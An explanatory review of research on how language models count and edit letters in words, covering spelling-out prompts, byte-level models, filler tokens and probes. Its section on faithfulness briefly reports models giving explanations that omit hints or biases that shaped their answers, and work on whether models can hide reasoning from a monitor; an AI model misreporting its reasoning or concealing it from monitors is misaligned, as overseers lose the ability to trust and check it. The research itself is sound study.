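*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints a long reply from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the model spells the word several times, contradicts itself and finally answers 2. The table follows the reply in order.

| What the model does | Result | Type of error |
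|---|---|---|
| Sets out to count all the letters in the word | The question was about the r's | Misread task |
| Calls it an eight-letter word | It has ten letters | Wrong direct answer, cause unclear |
| Spells it s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r | Reverses an e and an r and leaves out the y | Retrieval |
| Numbers these letters and gets nine | Correct for the letters it wrote | None |
| Spells the word correctly but again says nine letters | There are ten | Counting, or repetition of its earlier answer |
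| Numbers the correct letters from 1 to 10 | Correct | None |
| Wonders whether the word should have a y | The spelling was already right | Doubt about a correct result |
| Decides that the question must be about the r's | Correct | None |
| Lists the letters again, with R at positions 3, 8 and 9 | Correct | None |
| Reports two R's, at positions 3 and 8 | Overlooks the R at position 9 | Counting |
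| Answers 2 | Agrees with its last count | None |

The error that caused the wrong answer came when all ten letters were visible, separate and numbered, so it is a residual error in the counting computation. The misspelling is the most conspicuous mistake, but it didn't cause the wrong answer, because the misspelled version still has three r's and the model later corrected the spelling.

The list numbered each letter by its position in the word, which would have given the model the word's length but not the number of r's. To answer the question, the model still had to pick out all the r's at once. It missed the second of two neighboring r's, perhaps because they were next to each other, though a single reply isn't enough to establish that.

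Li and colleagues then strengthened the activity of one neuron by 10 percent and asked again. They had selected the neuron for its influence on whether the model's reasoning led to a correct answer. The model spelled the word correctly at the first attempt but then listed six r's, including one after the s and one after the a. Only two of the six entries described real r's, so the model overcounted despite spelling the word correctly.

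Next, the model went through the ten letters one at a time, numbering the r's and marking the other letters as not r's. It reached three, repeated the check with the same result and answered 3. Li and colleagues normally had the software choose the highest-scoring token at every step, so strengthening the neuron probably accounts for the difference between the replies. One selected example doesn't show that the neuron is responsible for counting. In the second reply, the spelling stayed the same, but the model corrected its count from six to three by checking each letter and keeping a total of the r's.

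## Does spelling a word out also repair insertion, deletion and reversal?

To edit the letters in a word, a model has to write a new word, usually in tokens that hide the letters again, whereas counting them only requires a number. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to insert an "a" after every "e" in "intelligence". The right answer is "intealligeancea", but GPT-4o wrote "intellaigenca". It put the first "a" in the wrong place, left out the one after the second "e", and replaced the final "e" with an "a" instead of adding one after it.

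Spelling the word out first repairs many errors in insertion, deletion and substitution, but a model can still make mistakes when it rejoins the letters. There is much less evidence on reversal.

### Good spelling, poor editing

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on edits to the letters of a word and, as a control, on the same edits to the words of a sentence. If a model can add a word after every "the" but can't add a letter after every "e", it understands the instruction but has trouble with the letters. The models spelled words well, but they edited sentences much better than words. Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 points higher on inserting words than on inserting letters. It deleted letters correctly 72 percent of the time, though the test used only the 1,000 most frequent English words.

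Xiong and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Gemma 2 9B. It correctly spelled 97.4 percent of 814 single-token English words. But when they asked whether a word contained a particular letter, it often answered yes when the letter wasn't there. For the worst letter, false yes answers outnumbered correct ones by more than ten to one.

That ratio depends on how rare the letter is, so the model may be more accurate than the ratio suggests. If a letter occurs in 2 percent of the words, a model that always finds it but also reports it in another 21 percent of the words makes about ten false claims for every correct one, yet is right about 79 percent of the words. In EXECUTE, the later version of CUTE, Edman and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B answered the same kind of question correctly 68.0 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Its knowledge of spelling therefore helps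 only a little when it has to tell whether a word contains a given letter.

Recognizing letters isn't enough for editing either. In EXECUTE, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly judged whether an English word contained a given letter 94.8 percent of the time and spelled 98.6 percent of words correctly, but it got only 15.9 percent of insertions right. That was still the highest insertion score of any model tested.

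### Editing visible letters in one pass

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether separating the letters helps before the model has written anything. In their example, the model must delete the "f" from "information". The correct answer, "inormation", begins with the token "in", so they compared the probability the model assigned to that token when the prompt contained the ordinary word and when it contained "i n f o r m a t i o n". Across 1,000 words, separating the letters raised the probability of the correct first token by a median of 143 percent.

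This is a relative increase, so a probability of 20 percent, for example, would rise to about 49 percent. The measure doesn't show how often the correct token became the model's first choice, or whether the rest of the word was right. But the model had written no steps at that point, so the increase is evidence that hidden letters interfere with direct edits.

The researchers compared the model's internal activations for "information" with those for versions containing some or all of the possible spaces, such as "in for mation", to find out how the model relates a word to its spelling. From layer 13 onward, the fully separated version was the most similar to the original. They take this as evidence of a strong internal link between a word and its letters. The partly separated versions may be a poor comparison, though, because "in for mation" contains the words "in" and "for", which could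 shift the activations away from the original meaning.

### Separate, edit, rebuild

Xiong and colleagues' method has the model edit a word in three stages. Applied to "intelligence", it works like this:

1. Separate the letters: i n t e l l i g e n c e.
2. Edit the separated letters: i n t e a l l i g e a n c e a.
3. Rebuild the word from the edited letters: intealligeancea.

The model has to supply the letters itself, so the first stage is a spelling-out prompt. In the second stage, it can copy the letters one by one, adding an "a" after each "e". The third stage joins the letters gradually, because a model that writes the whole word at once may "correct" it. The "alphabet" prompt from 2022 also merged its letters in stages.

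The test used the 1,000 most frequent English words and accepted only exact answers. For each word, the model had to delete every instance of one letter, replace each with another letter, or insert a new letter after each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the method and with a prompt that only told the model to show its reasoning step by step. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

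| Model | Deletion, written steps | Deletion, three stages | Insertion, written steps | Insertion, three stages | Substitution, written steps | Substitution, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 94.8 | 5.0 | 89.8 | 50.6 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1 | 91.8 | 46.2 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.4 | 72.2 | 12.4 | 63.8 | 31.0 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 76.9 | 10.2 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 69.4 |

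The three-stage method was better in every case, and insertion improved most. Deletion had less room to improve in the two OpenAI models, but insertion still improved more when measured by the share of errors removed. For GPT-4o mini, the method removed about 31 percent of the deletion errors and 65 percent of the insertion errors. Its accuracy fell as words got longer, but more slowly than with the other prompts.

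Step-by-step reasoning alone did not help GPT-3.5. With one worked example and no reasoning, it got 66.3 percent of the substitutions right, compared with 50.6 percent when it reasoned step by step. With four examples, it got 16.2 percent of the insertions right, compared with 5.0 percent when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step prompt contained no examples, so GPT-3.5 may have misunderstood some of the requests. Still, the results resemble those for counting, where GPT-4o mini did much better when told to update a counter at every letter than when told only to think step by step.

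The comparison doesn't show which stage is responsible for the improvement. The method makes the letters visible, gives the model a simple procedure for editing them and guides it through rebuilding the word, but Xiong and colleagues did not test it with any one of these removed. GPT-3.5's 85-point improvement on insertion therefore doesn't measure how much tokenization had obscured the letters. It does show that the model could recover them, because the user never supplied them.

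### When the model restores the familiar word

Xiong and colleagues also scored the three stages separately. Without worked examples, accuracy was 99.3 percent after the letters were separated, 89.6 percent after the edit and 63.6 percent after the word was rebuilt. They don't name the model or the task. The final score is far below what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini achieved with this method, so the figures probably come from one of the smaller models.

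If each score counts the words that are still right at that point, the model lost about one word in 100 while spelling, another ten while editing and 26 while rebuilding. Of the words it had edited correctly, it then rebuilt only about 71 percent:

0.636 ÷ 0.896 ≈ 0.71.

Adding one, two or three worked examples raised the final score by no more than five points.

The researchers call one common mistake auto-correction, in which the model returns the familiar word it started with instead of the edited string. It wrote "movies" instead of "moviesq", "include" instead of "iclude", and "chat" instead of "chac". This can happen even when the model has retrieved every letter and edited the list correctly, because it still has to turn "i c l u d e" into tokens, and "include" differs by one letter and is far more common in its training text than "iclude".

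A model that answers "include" when asked to delete the "n" from "include" may have made the edit and then rebuilt the word incorrectly, or it may never have made the edit. To tell which happened, a researcher has to read the letters the model wrote before its final answer. The following invented replies are all to this request.

| Letters after separating | Letters after editing | Final answer | What went wrong |
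|---|---|---|---|
| i n c l u d e | i c l u d e | include | Reassembly |
| i n c l u d e | i n c l u d e | include | The edit |
| i c l u d e | i c l u d e | iclude | Retrieval, though the answer is right |

In the last row, the model leaves out the "n" when it spells the word, leaving no "n" to delete. Xiong and colleagues print only the original words and final answers for their examples, so some of the apparent auto-corrections may be failed edits. The drop in accuracy between the second and third stages is better evidence that models have trouble reassembling the letters.

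Another common mistake was to leave the edit unfinished. When asked to replace every "a" in "data" with an "x", a model wrote "dxta" instead of "dxtx". The result isn't a familiar word, so auto-correction can't explain it. The model either stopped editing after the first match or never detected the second.

Standard tests can miss reassembly errors. CUTE and EXECUTE include "inverse spelling", in which the model has to join separated letters. Llama 3.3 did this correctly for 99.6 percent of English words in EXECUTE. But those letters always formed a real word, so a tendency to write familiar words would have helped. The test would need strings such as "i c l u d e" to show whether the model can join letters that don't form a word.

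### The same edits in unfamiliar symbols

Edman and colleagues suspected that familiarity also caused the poor results in EXECUTE. Llama 3.3 was nearly perfect at editing words in Amharic, though it is much weaker in that language than in English. Its tokenizer has few entries for Amharic and splits most characters into several bytes, so a character usually takes more than one token. The model also did well in Tamazight and Santali, which probably appeared rarely or never in its training data.

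To separate the effect of the language from the effect of the tokens, the researchers tested English in two altered forms. One replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character, which kept the words' structure but made them unrecognizable. The other kept the Latin letters but fed them to the model as individual bytes. The table gives Llama 3.3's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Ordinary English | English as bytes | English in Amharic characters |
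|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |
| Delete a letter | 67.5 | 78.8 | 98.9 |
| Substitute a letter | 51.4 | 61.5 | 95.5 |
| Swap two letters | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 |
| Insert a word in a sentence | 96.6 | 1.4 | 97.1 |

The prompts gave four worked examples with answers but no intermediate steps, so the model wasn't using a spelled-out procedure. Its results with Amharic characters show that it can follow the rules for inserting, deleting and swapping symbols, so its failures on ordinary English must come from something about English words or their tokens.

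Edman and colleagues blame a bias toward real words and grammatical sentences, which is weaker in a script that is largely unfamiliar to the model. The results with bytes seem to support them, since making the letters visible without disguising the words helped only a little. But the model rarely receives English text as single bytes, and in this format it sometimes responded with random capitals, extra spaces or endless repetition. Its accuracy fell from 96.6 to 1.4 percent at inserting whole words and from 99.6 percent to zero at inverse spelling. These problems with the format could have made it fail at editing letters even without a bias toward real words.

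The Amharic characters also make more than one stage easier. Each symbol is separate in the input, and the model writes its answer in pieces no larger than a symbol, so it doesn't have to find a multi-letter token with the right spelling. It also gets at least one forward pass for every symbol it writes, whereas in ordinary English a single pass may have to produce several edited letters. The experiment is good evidence that Llama 3.3 can do the edits, but it can't show how much of the trouble in English comes from retrieval and how much from reassembly.

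### Models that read and write bytes

A more direct approach is to train models that never use multi-letter tokens. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared subword models, which had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, with byte models, which had a vocabulary of 256. In the byte models, each letter of an English word was its own token, in both the prompt and the answer. Both families ranged from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, had the same basic design, and were trained further on tasks like those in CUTE before testing.

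The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, across the five sizes in each family. "Random strings" are meaningless sequences such as "bdj".

| Task | Subword models, words | Subword models, random strings | Byte models, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 51.7–81.8 | 99.0–99.8 | 99.8–100 |
| Inverse spelling | 59.9–82.0 | 87.3–97.6 | 100 |
| Insertion | 17.3–31.5 | 79.4–95.1 | 99.2–99.8 |
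| Deletion | 24.1–41.1 | 95.2–99.0 | 99.2–100 |
| Substitution | 17.2–32.0 | 78.4–94.8 | 99.5–100 |
| Swapping | 3.2–18.0 | 51.5–89.5 | 99.5–100 |

Even the smallest byte model was almost perfect at every edit. The largest subword model, with about 15 times as many parameters, got fewer than a third of the insertions right. So the edits themselves don't require a large model, at least when the model has been trained on them.

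Because of the additional training, the scores don't show how well byte models edit words without it. The subword models had the same kind of training, though, and it didn't close the gap.

The two families also differed in ways other than their tokens. A text contains about four and a half times as many bytes as subword tokens, so the byte models did more computation for the same text. Unlike the subword models, they also had extra embeddings for sequences of five to eight bytes and spent the first 30 percent of their training on groups of four bytes at a time. These differences probably made the byte models somewhat better in general, but not by enough to explain the results on CUTE. On 21 question-answering benchmarks, the largest byte model averaged 58.6 percent and the largest subword model 56.8 percent, while the gap on insertion was 68 points.

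The additional computation may still help with letters in particular. A byte model runs all its layers once for each letter it writes, whereas a subword model may write a common word in a single pass. Byte models also don't have to reassemble letters into larger tokens, because their answers consist of letters. The comparison shows that removing multi-letter tokens makes these edits easy to learn, but it doesn't show whether the main benefit comes from reading separate letters, writing them or running more passes.

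### Why random strings are easier than words

People find it easier to spell "there" than a meaningless string such as "bdj", but the reverse is true of Wang and colleagues' subword models. The likely reason is the tokenizer. "There" can reach the model as one token, whose spelling the model has to have learned. "Bdj" contains no common sequence, so it probably arrives as three separate letters that the model can copy.

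Random strings don't always have this advantage, because a string is easy to spell only if its letters reach the model separately. When Zhang and colleagues used random strings of a's and b's, the tokenizer joined many letters into chunks such as "abaa", and GPT-4o mini often miscounted the letters.

Comparing words with random strings avoids most of the problems of comparing two families of models, because the same model does both tasks. The largest subword model got 95.1 percent of insertions right in random strings but 31.5 percent in words. It had clearly learned how to insert a letter, so most of its errors on words must come from retrieving the letters, writing the unfamiliar result in tokens, or combining these steps with the edit.

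A rough calculation suggests that combining the jobs is a problem of its own. The largest subword model spelled 81.8 percent of words correctly and rebuilt 82.0 percent from their letters. If these skills and its 95.1 percent accuracy on random strings were independent, it should have managed

0.818 × 0.820 × 0.951 ≈ 0.64,

or 64 percent of the insertions in words. It managed half of that. The same calculation for the smallest model gives about 25 percent, closer to its actual score of 17.3 percent. As with Xiong and colleagues' method, a model may therefore do better if it writes out each stage instead of going straight to the result.

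A weakness of this estimate is that in inverse spelling the model rebuilds real words, while an insertion usually produces a non-word like "litltlle", the correct result of adding an "l" after every "t" in "little". Rebuilding such a string may be harder than the 82.0 percent suggests, especially for a model that tends to produce familiar words. In that case, reassembly alone could account for much of the shortfall. Giving the model the separated letters of "litltlle" to join would help settle this.

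### Adding the spelling to each token

Rabe and colleagues tested their spelling bee embeddings by training two models with roughly 800 million parameters on the same text in the same order, one with ordinary embeddings and one with each token's spelling added. They then compared the models' direct answers to three kinds of question about words of 4 to 10 letters.

| Task | Example | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling added |
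|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | a in "banana": 3 | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a position | third letter of "banana": n | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse the word | "cat": "tac" | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two models were trained on the same text and received the same number of tokens, so the gains of 14.8 points in counting and 5.9 points in naming letters are cleaner evidence about retrieval than most results from altered prompts. The ordinary model must have made some of its errors because it lacked usable information about the letters.

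The second model received the bytes of every token, marked with their positions, and still got most of the counts wrong. So having the letters in the embedding doesn't mean that the model has learned to use them. These were small models with comparatively little training, and a larger one might learn to use the letters better.

When Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of a random other token, the model still predicted ordinary text slightly better than the one without added spellings, so part of the general benefit does not depend on correct spelling. They report this control only for text prediction. Running it on the counting questions too would show whether the improvement there depends on the correct letters.

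Both models failed every reversal question, usually by writing the word forward, as in "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversal takes algorithmic reasoning as well as access to letters. That is plausible, but their method adds spellings only to the tokens the model reads. To write "taehw", the model has to choose output tokens without that help. The models may also have repeated the word because three examples weren't enough to show what "reversed" meant. With only 100 reversal questions, the test could have missed a true success rate of up to about 3 percent.

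### What makes reversal difficult?

Zhang and colleagues extend their argument about the fixed number of layers from counting to reversal, because they see both as tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

Reversal doesn't have this structure, because each letter of the answer can be found directly from the original word without first finding the others. In a word of n letters, letter k of the reversed word is letter n + 1 − k of the original. For example, the third letter of "strawberry" backward is letter 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 of the original, which is an r. A model that writes the answer one letter at a time also gets a new forward pass for each letter.

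In practice, the hard parts are finding the right positions and writing the result. Models are poor at naming the letter at a given position inside a token, and reversal requires this for every letter. Reversing "strawberry" also produces an unfamiliar string, "yrrebwarts". If the model writes it in multi-letter tokens, it has to choose tokens that contain the right letters in the new order.

Zhang and colleagues argue more convincingly that a model must also write its intermediate results in tokens. If it has reversed half of "strawberry" and writes "yrreb" as one or two long tokens, the next pass again has no direct access to the individual letters. The "alphabet" prompt avoided this by keeping the letters separate until the end. It also numbered them, so each step meant finding the next lower number instead of working out a position inside a token.

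That prompt is still the most direct example of spelling repairing a reversal, but the evidence for it is anecdotal and comes from GPT-3. The benchmarks offer only indirect evidence, because they test swapping two kinds of letter, while a reversal moves nearly every letter in the word. Edman, Schmid and Fraser left more complicated reordering out of CUTE because the models already did badly at swaps. Swapping became easy for Llama 3.3 with Amharic characters and for Wang and colleagues' byte models, so a model can move letters around when they are visible.

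A model can also write at length about reversing a string without carrying out the steps. *The Imitation Game* (2025) prints part of DeepSeek-R1's reply to a request to reverse a long passage. The model, which reasons before it answers, considered dividing the passage into parts and wrote a Python expression that would reverse it. It never went through the characters one by one, and its final answer was wrong. The answer began correctly, with "ecnatsbus lacigam lufrewop" for "powerful magical substance", so the model could retrieve and reverse the letters of at least some ordinary words. Its mistake came later, where a written list of characters would have given it a way to keep its place.

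## Does the model use the letters it has written?

A model that spells "strawberry" and then correctly answers 3 may not have counted the letters it wrote. The spelling and the right answer could occur together for at least three other reasons:

- Writing the letters gives the model more forward passes before it answers. It may use them to work on the original word, in which case any ten tokens would do.
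- The model may have memorized the answer. It would then give the same number with or without the spelling.
- Spelling a word may set off a routine from training, where a list of letters often came before a correct count. The format would then improve the answer even if the particular letters had no effect on it.

In each case, the improvement would not show that the model needed to see the letters.

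### The "hello" transcript

Xiong and colleagues print a reply in which a model clearly did not use what it had written. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, whether the letter "a" is in "hello". The reply went as follows:

1. The model answered yes.
2. It listed the letters as h, e, l, o and l, with the last two in the wrong order.
3. It went through the five positions one by one, this time in the right order, and correctly noted that none of the letters was an "a".
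4. It concluded that "a" was the fifth letter, although it had just said that the fifth letter was "o".
5. It answered yes again.

By the end of step 3, the model had retrieved all five letters and correctly compared each with the target. It failed at the next stage, when it had to use the result.

The "yes" in step 1 is a separate error, since the model gave it before writing any letters. It could come from faulty retrieval, a faulty comparison or a tendency to answer yes. The model then probably repeated this answer in its conclusion. A researcher could check this by changing the first word to "no" and leaving the letter checks as they are. If the conclusion changes to "no", it depended on the first word.

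Xiong and colleagues describe the example as extreme, so it can't show how often this happens. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) provides systematic evidence that reasoning doesn't help when it comes after the answer. It tested LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on joining the last letters of two words, so that "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae". LaMDA was right 5.8 percent of the time when it answered directly, 77.5 percent when it reasoned first, and never when it answered first and reasoned afterwards.

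### Tests that would settle the matter

Researchers can write the beginning of a model's reply and have the model finish it. This lets them change the spelling without changing the question. The table shows each explanation's idealized predictions when the question is how many r's are in "strawberry".

| Text before the answer | The model counts the written letters | The model needs only extra tokens | The model has memorized the answer | The format sets off a routine |
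|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Often wrong | Often wrong | 3 | Often wrong |
| s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| s, t, r, a, r, b, e, r, r, y | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dots, in the same number of tokens | Often wrong | 3 | 3 | Often wrong |

The altered spelling has an "r" in place of the "w". Removing an "r" would be worse, because models have often answered 2 to this question anyway. The test also needs a misspelling that leaves the count at 3, such as "o" in place of "e". If that changes the answer too, the misspelling may simply have confused the model.

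An altered spelling can also seem to have no effect because the model copies an answer from elsewhere in the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines this problem by corrupting written arithmetic. If the reasoning ends by stating an answer, a model may follow that statement regardless of the steps before it. The study therefore includes one version that removes the stated answer and another that replaces it with a wrong one. It also measures how often the model gives the same wrong answer when given only the question, so that the researchers don't attribute those cases to the written steps.

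For a spelling test, this means removing any sentence such as "There are 3" before the model continues. If a researcher changes a letter but leaves the running totals after it unchanged, the model has two conflicting records. Changing the letters in one trial and the totals in another would show which one its answer follows.

Supplying a correct spelling is most informative for words that the model misspells. If its counts improve, it is probably using the written letters, and its own misspellings caused some of the errors. If they don't improve, the model either isn't using the letters or can't count them. The altered spelling can help distinguish these cases.

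No published study appears to have altered a letter in a model's written spelling and checked whether the count changed to match. *Counting on Thinking* proposes two similar tests, supplying correct intermediate counts or altering the ones a model has written, but the team ran neither. In the replies they examined closely, the models' attention moved through the letters as the models counted, and the final answer drew partly on the written counts. The researchers caution that attention doesn't establish cause and that they selected these replies as illustrations.

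Models' own mistakes provide a natural version of the test. In the reply that Zhang and colleagues printed, GPT-4o mini lost some letters while copying a random string, and its final count matched the faulty copy, as it should if the model counts what it has written. Many such cases would be more convincing, but the misspelling and the wrong count could still have a common cause. If a model represents a chunk as containing two a's instead of three, it might write two and count two without using the written letters to produce the count. Researchers avoid this problem when they alter the letters themselves.

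### Dots in place of letters

Researchers have tested filler more often than altered spellings, and the results have changed as models have grown. In the 2022 test of joining last letters, LaMDA scored 5.8 percent when it answered directly, 7.2 percent when it wrote only dots before its answer, and 77.5 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. LaMDA's improvement therefore came almost entirely from the content of the text rather than the extra tokens.

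The same study provides evidence that the answers were not memorized. PaLM, a larger Google model with 540 billion parameters, was given worked examples of joining the last letters of two words, and then had to do the same with four. It was right 63.0 percent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and never when it answered directly. It had evidently learned a procedure it could extend to longer inputs.

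*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a model's reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning in 100 samples. The dots gave no benefit, according to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots*. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to use dots to solve two hard algorithmic problems that they couldn't solve directly, which showed that the architecture allows dots to help. But this took specialized training that was difficult to get right.

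Some recent large models benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* includes a letter task in which models must, for example, give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana (Chandigarh, so "h"). Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61 to 70 percent and Kimi K2's from 69 to 75 percent. The 2022 and 2023 results therefore no longer justify assuming that extra tokens have no effect on letter questions.

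Still, the improvement may have little to do with letters. The model has to recall the city's name before it can find the last letter, and the filler may help with the recall. The researchers looked for the name, rather than the letter, when they decoded the models' activations at the filler positions. Asking directly for the last letter of "Chandigarh", with and without filler dots, would show whether filler helps a model retrieve letters from a word it has been given.

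Letters can improve a model's answers even when they have nothing to do with the question. DeepSeek V3 answered questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" correctly 54 percent of the time without filler text and about 72 percent with enough of it. The alphabet worked about as well as dots, while scrambled filler was about 10 points less effective. A written spelling could therefore help partly by giving the model more positions at which to compute, even if the model also counts the letters.

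The researchers confirmed that the models used what they had computed at the filler dots. They took pairs of addition questions that differed only in the fact to recall, and copied the activations at the dots from the first question to the second. This moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens for the second question, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. The same method could be applied to the positions of written letters, but the researchers used it only on arithmetic.

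Filler also seems to work differently from written steps. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations in writing, each intermediate value became readable in its activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order across the layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. The researchers base this on a visual comparison for one task. If the same is true of counting, dots would give a model more room for a single-pass count but would not replace a running total, where each step starts from the last number written.

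### Does written reasoning determine the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* reviews several studies in which models' written reasoning was unfaithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used features of the worked examples to bias models' answers, and the models gave plausible explanations that did not mention those features. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had used.

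These findings are a reason to doubt a model's account of how it counted, but they concern influences that the reasoning omits. A model can leave out a hint and still depend on the steps it writes. A 2025 experiment by Zhu, Wang and Sui, described in the same review, is more relevant to spelling. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks and showed that the intermediate values it wrote causally affected its answers.

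A model is probably more likely to depend on its written steps when it needs them to do the task. In another 2025 study in the review, Emmons and colleagues argue that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they can't do a task without writing. GPT-4o mini rarely counted 30 to 40 random letters correctly without a written tally, so it probably didn't know the answer before writing one. With a short, common word, however, a strong model may know the answer before it writes the first letter.

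Even when a model uses its written steps, other influences can affect the answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested models on decoding ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The models wrote out their steps, yet they were substantially more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between 20 and 25 places, presumably because moving a letter forward one place is easier than moving it back 25. This pattern suggests that the models were carrying out the steps, but their answers were also biased toward likely text.

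### Why famous words are poor evidence

In screenshots Rabe and colleagues collected in late 2025, chatbots that could answer the usual question about "strawberry" failed on small variations of it. Gemini, for example, went wrong when the word had an extra "r" and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The researchers suspect that developers trained the models on the original question.

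Even without deliberate training, a model could learn the answer from ordinary web text, because the question has been widely discussed online. Either way, the model can answer 3 without finding or counting any letters. A spelling-out prompt can't improve an answer that is already right, and a correct answer after spelling doesn't show that the model used the spelling. Altering the spelling is also a weak test here, because a model that has learned to answer 3 may still do so after a change that would affect its answer for a less familiar word.

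*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a study of how website design influences AI agents, used letter counting to check that its reasoning settings worked. One question asked how many r's are in the familiar word "raspberry", and another asked how many w's are in "waspbewwy", the same word with every "r" changed to a "w". The correct answer to both is 3, and the target letters are in the same positions.

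With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 was right in 95 of 100 attempts at "raspberry" and in none of 100 at "waspbewwy". A memorized answer would produce this pattern, but GPT-5.4 may also know the spelling of "raspberry" much better, and the two words split into different tokens. It did well on some other invented words, correctly counting the five b's in "baspbebbby" 90 times out of 100 and the single "s" in "laspbelly" 99 times. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did badly on both "raspberry" and "waspbewwy", with 5 and 9 correct answers.

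Asking one question 100 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but a general conclusion requires testing many words. The substitution is a good way to create them because it keeps the length, the count and the positions fixed. Researchers would still have to check how the tokenizer splits each new word.

### Models that spell without being asked

The same experiment shows how often models in use in 2026 spell a word without being told to. The researchers asked six commercial models five short counting questions, each 100 times per setting, with reasoning mode off and with it set to high. They did not tell the models whether to spell the word. They checked the visible answer and hidden reasoning in every reply for letter-by-letter work. The table gives percentages of each model's 500 replies per setting.

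| Model | Reasoning off: spelled the word | Reasoning off: correct | Reasoning high: spelled the word | Reasoning high: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 76.8 | 88.6 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.4 | 32.6 | 76.4 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 67.8 | 74.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

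Turning off a model's reasoning mode does not guarantee that it will answer without spelling out the word. With reasoning set to high, the models spelled the word in 94 percent of replies, mostly in their hidden reasoning. With reasoning off, they still spelled it in 59 percent, but the differences between companies were large. The two Claude models usually spelled the word in their visible answers, while the two OpenAI models usually replied with one short sentence.

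The researchers report that the less a model spelled with reasoning off, the more it gained from turning reasoning on, and they call this relationship almost perfect. But GPT-5.4 spelled the word far less often than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (5.2 percent against 67.8) and gained slightly less from reasoning (23.2 points against 26.0). The comparison also can't show that the letters caused the gains, because turning reasoning on also gives the model many more tokens. For GPT-5.4-mini, the median reply went from no reasoning tokens to 65.

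Even with reasoning set to high, the models sometimes answered correctly without visibly spelling the word. GPT-5.4-mini must have done this in at least 19.6 percent of its replies, because it was right in 96.0 percent and spelled the word in only 76.4 percent. These could all be replies to the question of how many w's are in "raspberry", which made up a fifth of the test and which every model always answered correctly. They are therefore weak evidence that a model can answer harder questions without writing out the letters.

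The researchers say that models "routinely" list the letters correctly in their hidden reasoning and then give a wrong count, much as Llama did with "hello". Their own results suggest that this is rare. With reasoning set to high, the models gave only 20 wrong answers in 3,000 attempts, so at most 20 replies can have combined a correct list with a wrong answer. All 20 came from GPT-5.4-mini, and 19 were about "waspbewwy".

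The baseline is the more serious problem for experiments on spelling. Suppose a researcher asks Claude Haiku 4.5 a plain question with reasoning off, then adds an instruction to spell the word first. The model spelled the word in all 500 replies to the plain questions, so it would be spelling in both conditions. The researcher would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to spell.

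A better baseline limits the model's output to a single number and allows no hidden reasoning. Discarding the replies that contain a spelling would bias the result, because a model may spell out the words it is most likely to get wrong, leaving the easier ones in the direct-answer condition.

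## Is the correct count already inside the model before it spells the word?

A model that answers "1" to nearly every question about letters may have failed to count them, or it may have counted them but not used the result. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026), Datta and colleagues argue that models often compute the right count in their early and middle layers, and that a few components in the last layers then suppress it. If so, these errors don't come from a lack of information about the letters, and a spelling-out prompt must help in some way other than supplying that information.

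### A test of direct answers

Datta and colleagues wrote 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer, so each answer came from a single forward pass. They tested Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024.

The models were right about 33 percent of the time. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so this was no better than always answering "1". Qwen and Gemma mostly did answer "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers, whatever the word. Versions trained to follow instructions tended to alternate between "1" and "2" and reached about 40 percent. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

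### Reading the count from activations

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each letter at each layer. For each letter, they sampled 1,000 words for every count that was common enough, starting from zero. They trained the probes on 70 percent of these words and set aside another 15 percent for testing.

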